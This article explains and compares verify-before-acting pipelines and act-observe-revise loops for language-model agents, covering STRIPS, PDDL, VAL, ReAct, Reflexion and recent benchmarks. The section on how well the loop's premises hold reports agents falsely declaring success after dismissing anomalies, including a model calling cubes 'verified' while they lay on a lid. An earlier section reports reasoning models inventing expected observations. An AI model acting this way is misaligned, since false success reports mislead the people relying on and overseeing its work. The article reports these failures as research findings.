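# Checking plans before acting versus correcting after failure in language-model agents

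## Background: actions, states, plans and the two ways to control an agent

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, some of which takes the form of tool calls, such as a web search or a command to a server. The surrounding software runs each call and puts the result back into the model's input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of how organisations deploy such agents, calls this software the "harness" and treats the loop it runs as the defining feature of an agent, because getting results back lets the agent work in several steps and change its approach along the way. Examples of tools in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) range from a calculator to a full desktop environment, where a mistake does far more harm.

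Designers can control such an agent in two ways. In an act-observe-revise loop, the agent executes an action, reads the result and only then decides what to do next or what to fix. The loop can correct an error only if the error shows up in what the agent reads while the agent can still act on it. In a verify-before-acting pipeline, a checker compares a plan, or a single action, with an explicit model or rule before the agent executes it. This requires a model or rule that matches the world in the respects that matter. A system can use both methods, for instance by checking each action in a loop before executing it.

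An invented example will serve throughout. An agent has to move a database from server A to server B and retire A. It has three actions. *Copy* writes the data from one server to the other. *Check* looks at what a server holds and changes nothing. *Delete* wipes the data from a server, and a standing rule forbids this unless the other server also holds the data. The agent has finished when the data are on B and gone from A.

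### STRIPS and PLANEX

The contrast is about half a century older than language-model agents. Around 1970, a group at the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a mobile robot that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planning program was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Given a description of the world and a goal, STRIPS searched for a sequence of "operators" that would turn the description into one where the goal held. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, distinguished each operator, which changes the description during planning, from its corresponding routine, which moves the robot. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, wrote that executing the actions corresponding to the operators would "presumably" change the world so as to accomplish the task.

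The robot Shakey often reached a different state from the one its planner, STRIPS, had predicted, because the world model was wrong, the robot's machinery was imprecise, or both. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, therefore described a second program, PLANEX, which supervised the plan while it ran and could repeat a failed step or call for a new plan. Fikes works through an anticipated run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot's model has one box in the wrong place, omits another and lists a closed door as open. STRIPS makes a plan that is correct according to that model, and the robot discovers the errors only while carrying it out, when it bumps into the unlisted box, makes no contact where the misplaced one should be, and finds the door closed.

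Few researchers had needed such a supervisor before, because most work on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where each action has its specified effect. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) made the general point that a robot must be able to monitor how well its plan is going when its software cannot fully model its environment. STRIPS and PLANEX were two parts of one system, and nobody at the time presented them as competing approaches.

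### The planning task

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that grew from this work, and it has an exact definition of the problem. In the version that Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use, a planning task has five parts, Π = ⟨*S*, *A*, γ, *s*₀, *G*⟩:

- *S* is the set of states, each a description of how things stand at one moment.
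- *A* is the set of actions.
- γ is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- *s*₀ is the initial state.
- *G* is the set of goal states, a subset of *S*.

The transition function γ is partial, meaning that it is undefined for some pairs of state and action. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* exactly when γ(*s*, *a*) is defined. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ. It is executable if every action is applicable in the state produced by the previous actions, and valid if it is executable and the last state belongs to *G*.

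For the database, a state only needs to record the set of servers that hold the data, so there are four states: {A}, {A, B}, {B} and ∅. The initial state is {A} and the only goal state is {B}. Copying from A to B gives γ({A}, copy) = {A, B}, and wiping A then gives γ({A, B}, delete) = {B}. But γ({A}, delete) is undefined because of the rule against wiping the only copy.

So the plan "copy, delete" is valid. The plan "copy" is executable but doesn't reach the goal, and "delete, copy" fails at its first step. An overall success rate doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure. It can also miss a fault entirely, because an agent may take an illegal step and still reach its goal, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out.

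The definition is simple because it relies on several assumptions. One is that each action has exactly one outcome in each state. Fikes and Nilsson list three more for STRIPS: only one action could occur at a time, actions were in effect instantaneous, and nothing changed except through the planned actions. The last assumption routinely fails on a server that other people are also using.

### Preconditions and effects in PDDL

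Listing γ state by state is impractical for tasks of realistic size, since *n* facts that can each be true or false make 2ⁿ states. Planners instead use an action model, which gives each action's preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the changes it makes. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition where different programs had to work on the same problems. They wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain without any advice on how to solve problems in it.

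In PDDL, *copy* and *delete* take a few lines:

```
(:action copy
  :parameters (?d - database ?from ?to - server)
  :precondition (on ?d ?from)
  :effect (on ?d ?to))

(:action delete
  :parameters (?d - database ?from ?to - server)
  :precondition (and (on ?d ?from) (on ?d ?to)
                     (not (= ?from ?to)))
  :effect (not (on ?d ?from)))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. The second precondition of *delete* is the rule that the other server must hold the data. These definitions belong to the domain, the part of a PDDL description that many tasks can share. A separate problem definition supplies the particular objects, the initial state and the goal:

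```
(:objects db - database A B - server)
(:init (on db A))
(:goal (and (on db B) (not (on db A))))
```

Two conventions keep this short. Facts not listed in `:init` are false, so B starts out empty. An action changes only the facts listed in its effect, so copying leaves the original on A. The second convention goes back to STRIPS. An earlier system, by Cordell Green, needed a special axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged (for example, that moving the robot does not move the boxes), and Nilsson and Fikes found it easier to list only what changes.

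A predicate such as `on` has no intrinsic meaning to a planner, as the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns. It is defined only by the facts that hold at the start and the ways in which actions change them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested the effect of names by replacing every name in a set of planning tasks with a random string. The renaming made no difference to classical planning programs, the best of which solved 234 of 360 tasks. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote its plans directly, solved 245 with the ordinary names and 231 with the random ones. The ordinary names evidently helped it somewhat, though it relied on them less than earlier models had.

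These lines therefore do not distinguish a complete copy of the database from a partial one. A designer who needs that distinction has to add a predicate for it.

*Check* does not appear in the PDDL above because it has no effects. The guide calls an action without effects "pretty useless", which is fair within a classical model. Every copy succeeds in such a model, so checking reveals nothing new, and a planner looking for the shortest plan will leave *check* out.

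### Looking and changing, offline and online

*Check* is a sensing action (epistemic, in the older terminology), which gathers information without changing the world. *Copy* and *delete* are state-changing, or ontic, actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built this distinction into a test environment for agents, where a sensing call returns an observation but a state-changing call returns only an acknowledgement that it has gone through. To learn more, the agent has to make a sensing call.

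*ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents that work with large sets of tools, describes an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent never receives the state of the world, only observations such as a user's message or a tool's output. It chooses its next action based on the latest observation and whatever it has retained of the earlier ones. An agent that receives the message "copy OK" has observed the message, but not the contents of server B, which are part of the state.

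Sensing matters most to an agent that acts online, choosing each action based on everything it has done and observed so far. An offline planner works out a complete plan before the first action, from the task description alone. A language model that drafts a plan, criticises it and rewrites it ten times is still planning offline, because it gets no new information from the environment between drafts. The textbook section *Designing Agents* describes an agent that ignores its sensors even while acting and predicts each new state from the last, which navigators call dead reckoning. This may work well enough in a deterministic, fully observable world, but errors accumulate when, for example, a wheel slips, and the textbook recommends combining prediction with sensing.

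Offline and online planning correspond only roughly to the two regimes. A verify-before-acting pipeline usually checks a whole plan made offline, but a checker can equally well vet single actions as an online agent proposes them.

In principle, the online agent has the advantage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their environment, an online agent with enough calls can always match an offline planner by looking up the task description, planning exactly as the offline planner would, and executing the result. In their tests, however, the best offline configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks and the best online one solved 40%. These results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, because the language models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of them trained for long reasoning. A single inapplicable action also ended the episode,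 which is harsh on an agent that learns by trying. Even so, the online agents could check the current state at any point, and the instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but only 7.3% of their actions came after a fresh look.

### The truncated copy

Now suppose the transfer stops partway. Server B receives 60% of the rows, but the copying tool still returns "copy OK".

In the pipeline, a validator, which is a program that steps through a plan in the model, correctly accepts "copy, delete" as valid. After the agent executes both steps, server A is empty, server B holds 60% of the database, and the remaining rows no longer exist on either server. The model included a rule against wiping the only copy, but the rule did not prevent the loss because its precondition, `(on db B)`, became true in the model as soon as *copy* had run. The agent cannot lose the database in this model, because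 no sequence of actions leads from the initial state to ∅, the state in which neither server holds the data.

The act-observe-revise loop starts without a plan. The agent runs *copy*, reads "copy OK", concludes that the data are on B and runs *delete*. It loses the same rows even though it observed the result of *copy* before choosing *delete*, as the loop requires. If it later discovers that rows are missing, it can't copy them again because the data on A are gone.

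PLANEX had the same weakness. Fikes and Nilsson note that their monitor made no allowance for faulty robot sensors and did not collect more data when it could not determine whether a condition held.

Running *check* on B between the two steps would have saved the data under either regime, if it compared the rows on the two servers rather than just looking for a database with the right name. But nothing prompted the agent to run it, because the plan was valid without it and the loop had already received a message that looked like success.

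## Acting, observing and revising: ReAct and Reflexion

Two early designs gave the act-observe-revise loop its usual form. In ReAct (2022), a language model writes down its reasoning between actions. In Reflexion (2023), the model attempts a whole task and, if it fails, writes a note on why before starting again.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an online agent, whose record of past observations and actions it calls the "context". *ReAct* lets the model write "thoughts" as well as actions. Thoughts are free text, such as a list of drawers to search. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and can influence what the model writes next.

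```
context = instructions, worked examples, task, first observation
repeat until the task ends or the steps run out:
    output = model(context)            # a thought or an action
    add output to context
    if output is an action:
        observation = execute(output)
        add observation to context
```

The worked examples are similar tasks for which a person has written out the thoughts, actions and observations. The loop has no separate step for detecting errors. If the copying tool returns "copy OK", that text is added to the context like any other, and it goes unchecked unless the model checks it in its next output.

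Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large model for its time, without training it further. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the agent types commands such as "open drawer 6" to complete tasks such as examining a mug under a desk lamp. The agent must go to a drawer to find out what it holds. With the best of six ReAct prompts, the agent solved 71% of 134 games, and the average across the six was 57%. With the best prompt that left out written thoughts, it solved 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, solved 37%. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, ReAct met 40.0% of shopping requests, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

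The model received an observation after every action with both prompts, so these comparisons measure the value of the thoughts. A test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, gives better evidence for the value of observing. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, with a model that reasoned from memory. The scores were close (27.4% for ReAct and 29.4% for memory alone), but in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. ReAct instead got stuck repeating the same thought and action, or failed to recover from a useless search result.

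### What the worked examples contributed

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, kept the ALFWorld loop and changed the worked examples. When they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, the success rate rose from 27.6% to 46.6% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 23.3% to 43.3% with GPT-4, but fell from 56.6% to 50% with Claude Opus. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase with nothing about the task did little harm to the three GPT models they tested, but Claude Opus dropped to 30%.

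The choice of examples mattered far more. When both examples came from a different type of household task, no model solved more than 6.6% of the games, even though the task types share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating similar examples more than reasoning. This is a serious objection to the original explanation of ReAct's success, but not much of an objection to observing, because the agent still received an observation after each action in every variant.

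Later work supports the point about examples. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested agents on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. Agents scored 29 points higher when shown the solution to the most similar known task than when shown no example, and 16 points higher than when shown a fixed, hand-written example.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, need the examples less. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested ReAct and Reflexion with both ordinary language models and reasoning models. Without examples, the ordinary model GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% on ALFWorld. The reasoning models fell much less, DeepSeek-R1 from 84% to 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89% to 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better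 without written thoughts, solving three more tasks out of 55.

The same study found a new fault in reasoning models, which sometimes wrote out several actions in advance, along with the observations they expected, instead of waiting for the real ones. The resulting transcript looks like a ReAct run, even though the agent is no longer observing anything.

### Reflexion

ReAct can correct an error only within one attempt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, put a second loop around the first:

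```
memory = empty
repeat until success or no attempts remain:
    reset the environment
    record = attempt(task, memory)     # for example, one ReAct run
    signal = evaluate(record)
    if signal is success: stop
    lesson = reflect(record, signal, memory)
    add lesson to memory, keeping only the last few
```

The model's parameters don't change, so whatever it learns is in the text of the lessons. The success signal can come from a simple rule, a known correct answer, a set of tests or another call to a language model.

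An ALFWorld transcript in Reflexion shows how a written lesson can help an agent on its next attempt. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, and then looked for a lamp on desk 2, where there was none. It wrote that it had found one there, and its two attempts to use it returned "Nothing happens." Afterward, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug first again, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The advice about the order was evidently unnecessary. The useful part was the lamp's location, which was still correct because the reset had restored the same room.

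With GPT-3 as the model, ReAct plus reflection solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of learning. Shinn and colleagues had the agent reflect when it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. The comparison agent could also restart, but without lessons from earlier attempts, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The agent with reflection scored 22 points higher.

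In the coding experiments, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and revised its program when they failed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. It did worse on MBPP because its tests missed more errors. Of the MBPP programs that passed the tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submits a program once it passes, so it never revised these.

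Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written lessons, the agent again solved 60%. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and went on to damage it. The gain and the drop are each only four problems, but the drop fits the method's logic, since the agent needs a reliable success signal to stop at the right time.

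Such a signal is not always available. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) points out that a program can check whether code runs or a number satisfies an equation, but checking other tasks may require having the correct answers in advance.

Reflexion also needs an environment that can be reset. Suppose the database agent deletes the original after a truncated copy, then writes itself the correct lesson, to compare the rows before deleting. This may save the next database, but a second attempt at the same task would begin with server A empty. ReAct needs no reset because it doesn't start the task over, but this also means it must continue from whatever state its earlier actions left.

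### A lesson or just another try

A second attempt can succeed by luck, so Reflexion should be compared with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but remembers nothing from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues generally found higher scores with Reflexion than with ReAct, but Reflexion had up to five rounds, so their result combines the effect of extra attempts with the effect of memory.

Several studies from 2026 separate them. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models up to six attempts at web tasks. *DecompGym* (2026) had models design algorithms for optimisation problems. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, retried failed repairs of real bugs in Python projects. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated robot arm and keep the whole history of earlier attempts instead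 of a short lesson.

| Setting | Plain retry | Retry with memory of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano, six attempts | 39% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues: WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX, six attempts | 50% | 46% |
| *DecompGym*: one retry after 119 failures | 67 solved | 94 solved |
| Ye and colleagues: one retry after 181 failures | 54 fixed | 67 fixed |
| Xie and colleagues: GPT-6 Astra, three attempts | 62% | 86% |

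Memory usually helps, but not reliably. The gain in the Python repairs was not statistically significant, and the written lesson did no better than the raw transcript of the failed attempt. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found no advantage for reflection over an unguided rerun with the same number of attempts. In *DecompGym*, the lead of 27 problems shrank to seven after ten attempts, so the lessons mostly helped the agent succeed sooner.

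A lesson can also do harm by tying every later attempt to one explanation. When Bai and colleagues reran ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini, agents solved 76.1% of the games if they always saw their lessons and 74.6% if they never did. The two groups solved partly different games. Agents that saw their lessons about three times out of four did best, solving 81.3%.

### Learning facts that no description contained

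The large gain in the robot experiments probably comes from their design. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. For example, a lock opens only anticlockwise, a card is too thin for the gripper to pick up from above, or a transparent lid covers a box. The agent can discover the trap only by running into it. Xie and colleagues checked that, in every instance, a scripted program that accounted for the trap succeeded and one that ignored it failed. GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 86.7% within three. In one run it failed to pick up the card, and after the reset it slid the card to the edge of its board and gripped the part that stuck out.

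This is the main advantage of the loop, and a verify-before-acting pipeline has no equivalent. As with the truncated copy, a validator will accept a plan that lowers an object straight into the box if the action model leaves out the lid. The loop needs no such model, only a way to act and a way to see the result. It can then learn things that nobody thought to write down, such as that server B has a storage limit, or that the copying tool stops after a million rows and still reports success. It also saves the work of writing a model for each new tool and keeping it up to date. The advantage is smaller where a complete and correct description already exists, and the offline planners of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did better than their online agents.

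The price is that the agent often has to fail first. Whether that is acceptable depends on four premises:

1. Errors show in what the agent observes.
2. They show in time.
3. The agent finds the right cause.
4. The goal can still be reached afterwards.

### How well the premises hold

Errors that come with an error message are easy to catch. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools of six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even 58.8% overstates their ability to detect such faults, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. Instructing them to check each result made no difference. The truncated copy is also a fault without an error message,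 and *Outcome Monitors* (2026) notes that a traditional loop leaves both detection and recovery to the model's reading of the raw output.

Stronger agents still explain away signs of failure. In one robot task, Claude Opus 5.5 recorded that a cube had stopped descending too early, assumed the cube had reached the floor of the box, and let go. It then reported the cubes as "resting flat and verified" while they lay on the transparent lid. On tasks with such subtle failures, 69% of the false reports of success by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 came after the model had recorded an anomaly and dismissed it.

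An error also has to become visible before the agent declares the task finished or does something it can't reverse. This often happens. In 87% of GPT-6 Astra's successful first attempts, the agent repaired an earlier mistake. But agents rarely recheck steps they have marked as finished. In about half of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at tasks with several subgoals, a later movement undid a finished step, for instance by knocking a block out of place. Across the models that Xie and colleagues examined, agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of such cases.

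Finding the cause of a failure is harder than fixing it, at least for the best models. Xie and colleagues restarted agents after failed attempts and varied what they told the agents. Opus 5.5 succeeded 43% of the time when they told it only that the attempt had failed, and 93% of the time when they also told it the hidden cause. Agents that missed the cause mostly attributed the failure to clumsy movement and adjusted their speed or force.

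A wrong diagnosis can persist once it is in memory. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld and found 16 games in which the agent kept writing nearly the same lesson. None of its 121 lessons in those games mentioned the right object. In one game the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, and 14 lessons in a row were about a tomato and a microwave. Erasing the memory of the model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, solved only two of the 16 games, so most were too hard for it. Beyond these games, the type of feedback seems to matter. The agent got stuck on 32% to 82% of tasks when it learned only whether it had passed or failed, and on 17% when unit tests identified the failing case. *BenchTrace* (2026) reports that identifying the failed step without understanding the cause was associated with more repeated failures.

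Most of these experiments cannot test the last premise, that the goal can still be reached. ALFWorld and WebShop restart on request, and Kraishan designed the faults so that recovery was always possible. Xie and colleagues point out that a reset in their simulator represents a person coming in to rearrange the room. Even a person cannot restore the starting state after some actions, such as wiping the only complete database.

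### Software under tests

All four premises are most nearly true when an agent repairs software in a disposable copy. A failing test reveals the error before anyone uses the program, and the error message often points towards the cause. If the agent ruins the code, it can throw the copy away and start again with a new one.

This is also where agents have had some of their clearest successes. In SWE-bench, agents try to fix reported problems in real open-source projects. According to *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), the official evaluation applies the agent's changes in a clean container and runs the tests there. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that an early agent solved about 12.5% of the tasks, and that the best agents passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. The later figures come from a vetted subset, so the improvement is somewhat smaller than they suggest.

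It is less clear how much of this success comes from the loop. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which restricting commercial agents' ability to run tests changed their success rate by only 1.25 points. Strong models may often write the right fix without the feedback. A change can also pass permissive tests without doing what the developers wanted, as *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) notes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, retries given the earlier test results more often produced fixes that broke something else.

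Software testing also belongs to both regimes. In a copy of the program, the agent acts first and reads the test results afterwards. For the program that people actually use, the same tests are a check before acting, and somebody had to write down in advance what counts as correct. The database agent could likewise rehearse the move on duplicates of both servers. The rehearsal would reveal the truncated copy only if the agent compared the rows and the duplicates were large enough to trigger the fault.

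## Translating a task into a formal model and checking the plan

In planning, the PDDL domain and problem set down what counts as correct, as tests do for software. Most people can't write PDDL, but a language model can draft it from an ordinary description. The full pipeline has four steps:

1. The language model writes the domain and the problem.
2. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
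3. A validator steps through the sequence in the model.
4. If something fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which revises its work.

The planner can also return error messages, for instance when it cannot parse the PDDL. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (2025) describes one version of the last step that uses only the planner's errors and another that also uses the validator's. The agent has not yet acted, so a mistake at this stage wastes only computing time.

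Few systems include every step, and systems differ mainly in what produces the plan. In LLM+P, the language model only translates the task, and a planner produces the plan. In the LLM-Modulo framework, the language model proposes plans, and separate checkers accept or reject them. A language model can also plan alone, and a validator then checks the finished plan.

### Leaving the planning to a planner

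In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a human expert wrote the domain. GPT-4 wrote the problem file from a task description in English, using one example of a description and its PDDL as a guide. Fast Downward, a classical planner, then computed a plan, and GPT-4 translated it into English.

LLM+P was tested on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. It solved 85% to 100% of the tasks in five of them, while GPT-4 planning alone solved at most 60% in any domain. LLM+P solved only 20% in Termes, where a robot builds towers, and none in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles. Most failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner could not find a route. Without an example in its prompt, GPT-4 wrote no usable problem files. In one attempt it invented a predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that the bottom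 block was on the table.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the domain as well. It wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the predicates it had introduced. It then went through all the actions again, because an earlier action might need a precondition that uses a predicate introduced for a later one.

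People with PDDL expertise found 59 errors in the resulting 41 actions. Only three were syntax errors, which a program can detect, and the other 56 were factual. For instance, one action let a robot pick up an object that had other things stacked on it. A person had to find the factual errors, and GPT-4 then corrected all of them after 59 messages in plain English.

Guan and colleagues then used the corrected models for 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks:

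| Method | Household | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with up to eight rounds of validator feedback | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

The planner failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 with feedback often got stuck and submitted the same rejected plan again.

The planner was limited to the information in the PDDL, so its plans sometimes included strange but legal actions, such as putting a knife down on a toaster. Some instructions also required an order that the available predicates could not express, such as heating a potato before mashing it. GPT-4's plans always followed the required order, even when the plans were not executable.

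### How VAL checks a plan

Guan and colleagues used VAL, the standard validator for PDDL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, explain that it was first developed for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For a plan without timing, the method is short:

```
state = initial state
for each action in the plan:
    if a precondition is false in state: report it; the plan is invalid
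    remove the facts that the action makes false
    add the facts that the action makes true
if a goal condition is false in state: report it; the plan is invalid
otherwise: the plan is valid
```

VAL doesn't search for anything, and it doesn't matter whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan. For "copy, delete" in the database example, the check runs as follows:

| Action | State before | Preconditions | State after |
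|---|---|---|---|
| `(copy db A B)` | `(on db A)` | `(on db A)` is true | `(on db A)`, `(on db B)` |
| `(delete db A B)` | `(on db A)`, `(on db B)` | `(on db A)` and `(on db B)` are true, and A and B are different servers | `(on db B)` |

The goal requires `(on db B)` to be true and `(on db A)` to be false. Both conditions hold in the last state, so the plan is valid.

For "delete, copy", VAL starts from the same state, `(on db A)`. The first action is now `(delete db A B)`. The data are on A, and A and B are different servers, but `(on db B)` is false. The plan fails here, and VAL's report amounts to this:

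```
Step 1, (delete db A B): unsatisfied precondition
Advice: set (on db B) to true
```

When a precondition has several parts that must all hold, VAL's advice lists only those that are false. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long precondition but fails only because the machine is switched off. If VAL reported only the failure, the user would have to work out which part was false. VAL treats goals the same way. For a plan containing only "copy", it would advise setting `(on db A)` to false.

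Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the unmet conditions into English and added them to the language model's planning conversation. The database agent would receive the message that step 1 cannot be executed because the data are not on server B.

The advice includes the missing condition but not the action that would bring it about. That action is easy to find here because only *copy* can put data on a server, but one repair can create the need for another. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes an example based on Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose mission had failed in 2003. The plan was to photograph a rock through a microscope that was neither focused nor in position. An extension of VAL added the only action that could focus the microscope, but that action also had an unmet precondition. The software left this precondition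 for the next round so that a person could review each repair.

### Soundness and completeness

Two terms from logic describe what each part of the pipeline can guarantee:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Every plan it returns is valid. | If a valid plan exists, it returns one. |
| Validator | Every plan it accepts is valid. | It accepts every valid plan. |
| Generate-and-test loop | Every plan it releases is valid. | If a valid plan exists, it eventually releases one. |

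"Valid" here always means valid according to the given model, which may not match the world.

Most classical planners are sound and complete, but completeness assumes enough time and memory, and a planner may run out of either long before it has searched all the states. If it finishes the search without finding a plan, it has proved that none exists. In the database example, a planner given the goal ∅, where neither server holds the data, would explore {A}, {A, B} and {B}, run out of new states, and report that ∅ is unreachable.

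Validation is easier, because an ordinary plan has finitely many steps and each step has finitely many preconditions. It becomes harder when quantities change continuously. To check that a lander's battery never falls below a minimum, for example, VAL has to solve differential equations, and it handles only certain classes of them.

In a generate-and-test loop, a generator proposes up to *K* plans, one at a time, and the loop releases the first one that the validator accepts. If the validator is sound, so is the loop, because every released plan has passed the validator. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the generator, and would hold even if the generator strung actions together at random.

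Completeness, on the other hand, depends on the generator, since the loop can only release a plan that the generator has proposed. If each proposal had an independent probability *p* of being valid, the loop would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.3 and ten proposals, the chance of at least one valid plan is 97%. But if the generator never produces a valid plan for some task, *p* = 0 and extra rounds can't help. The calculation also assumes that proposals are independent, but GPT-4 kept repeating rejected plans. A run of rejections doesn't prove that a task is impossible, whereas an exhaustive search that finds no plan does.

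### Letting the language model propose plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but were good at suggesting candidate plans. Their LLM-Modulo framework sends each candidate to a set of checkers called critics. Hard critics test correctness, and VAL can serve as one. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt. The framework releases a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

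They thought the language model should do more than translate. A planner accepts only problems that its input language can express, whereas a designer can add a separate critic for each kind of constraint, such as a budget or a timetable. They conceded that a planner may use orders of magnitude less computing on problems it can handle.

Guan and colleagues' results support that concession, because the planner solved at least twice as many tasks as GPT-4 with feedback. The potato example supports the case for LLM-Modulo, because the language model could follow an instruction that the PDDL could not express.

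Early tests showed how a weak plan generator limits success. With feedback from VAL, a language model solved 82% of tasks within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, and 70% in a delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocksworld but disguised names. VAL was equally reliable in all three domains, but the model rarely proposed a plausible plan in Mystery Blocksworld.

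Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, applied the framework to travel and scheduling. The critics checked matters such as whether a flight existed or a meeting clashed with someone's calendar. These are the success rates with one direct answer and with up to ten rounds of criticism:

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with critics |
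|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends across a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics helped in every case, but many tasks remained unsolved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of the trips in ten rounds. It would have solved about 99% if every attempt at every trip had an independent 39.4% chance of success, so most of the trips it failed at first were probably beyond it, even with feedback. On the 200 hardest trips, with ten cities each, the critics raised its total from 8 to 15. The smaller GPT-4o-mini solved none of these trips, with or without the critics.

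GPT-4o's rise from 3.4% to 40.0% is harder to interpret, because on its own it did worse than GPT-4o-mini, which solved 6.2%. The loop also sent back answers in the wrong format, which may account for some of the gain.

The critics were also unusually good, because Gundawar and colleagues took them from the benchmarks' own scoring code. Someone planning real trips would have to write their own. That may not be very hard, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that worked equally well after small corrections to syntax and function calls. But even a sound critic checks only the rules it contains. In the meeting task, the aim was to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only that each meeting was feasible, so it would accept a plan to meet just one friend.

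### Language models that plan alone

These designs were a response to language models' weakness at planning. In tests that Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2024, the best model, given no example to follow, solved 59% of small Blocksworld tasks and none of the disguised ones.

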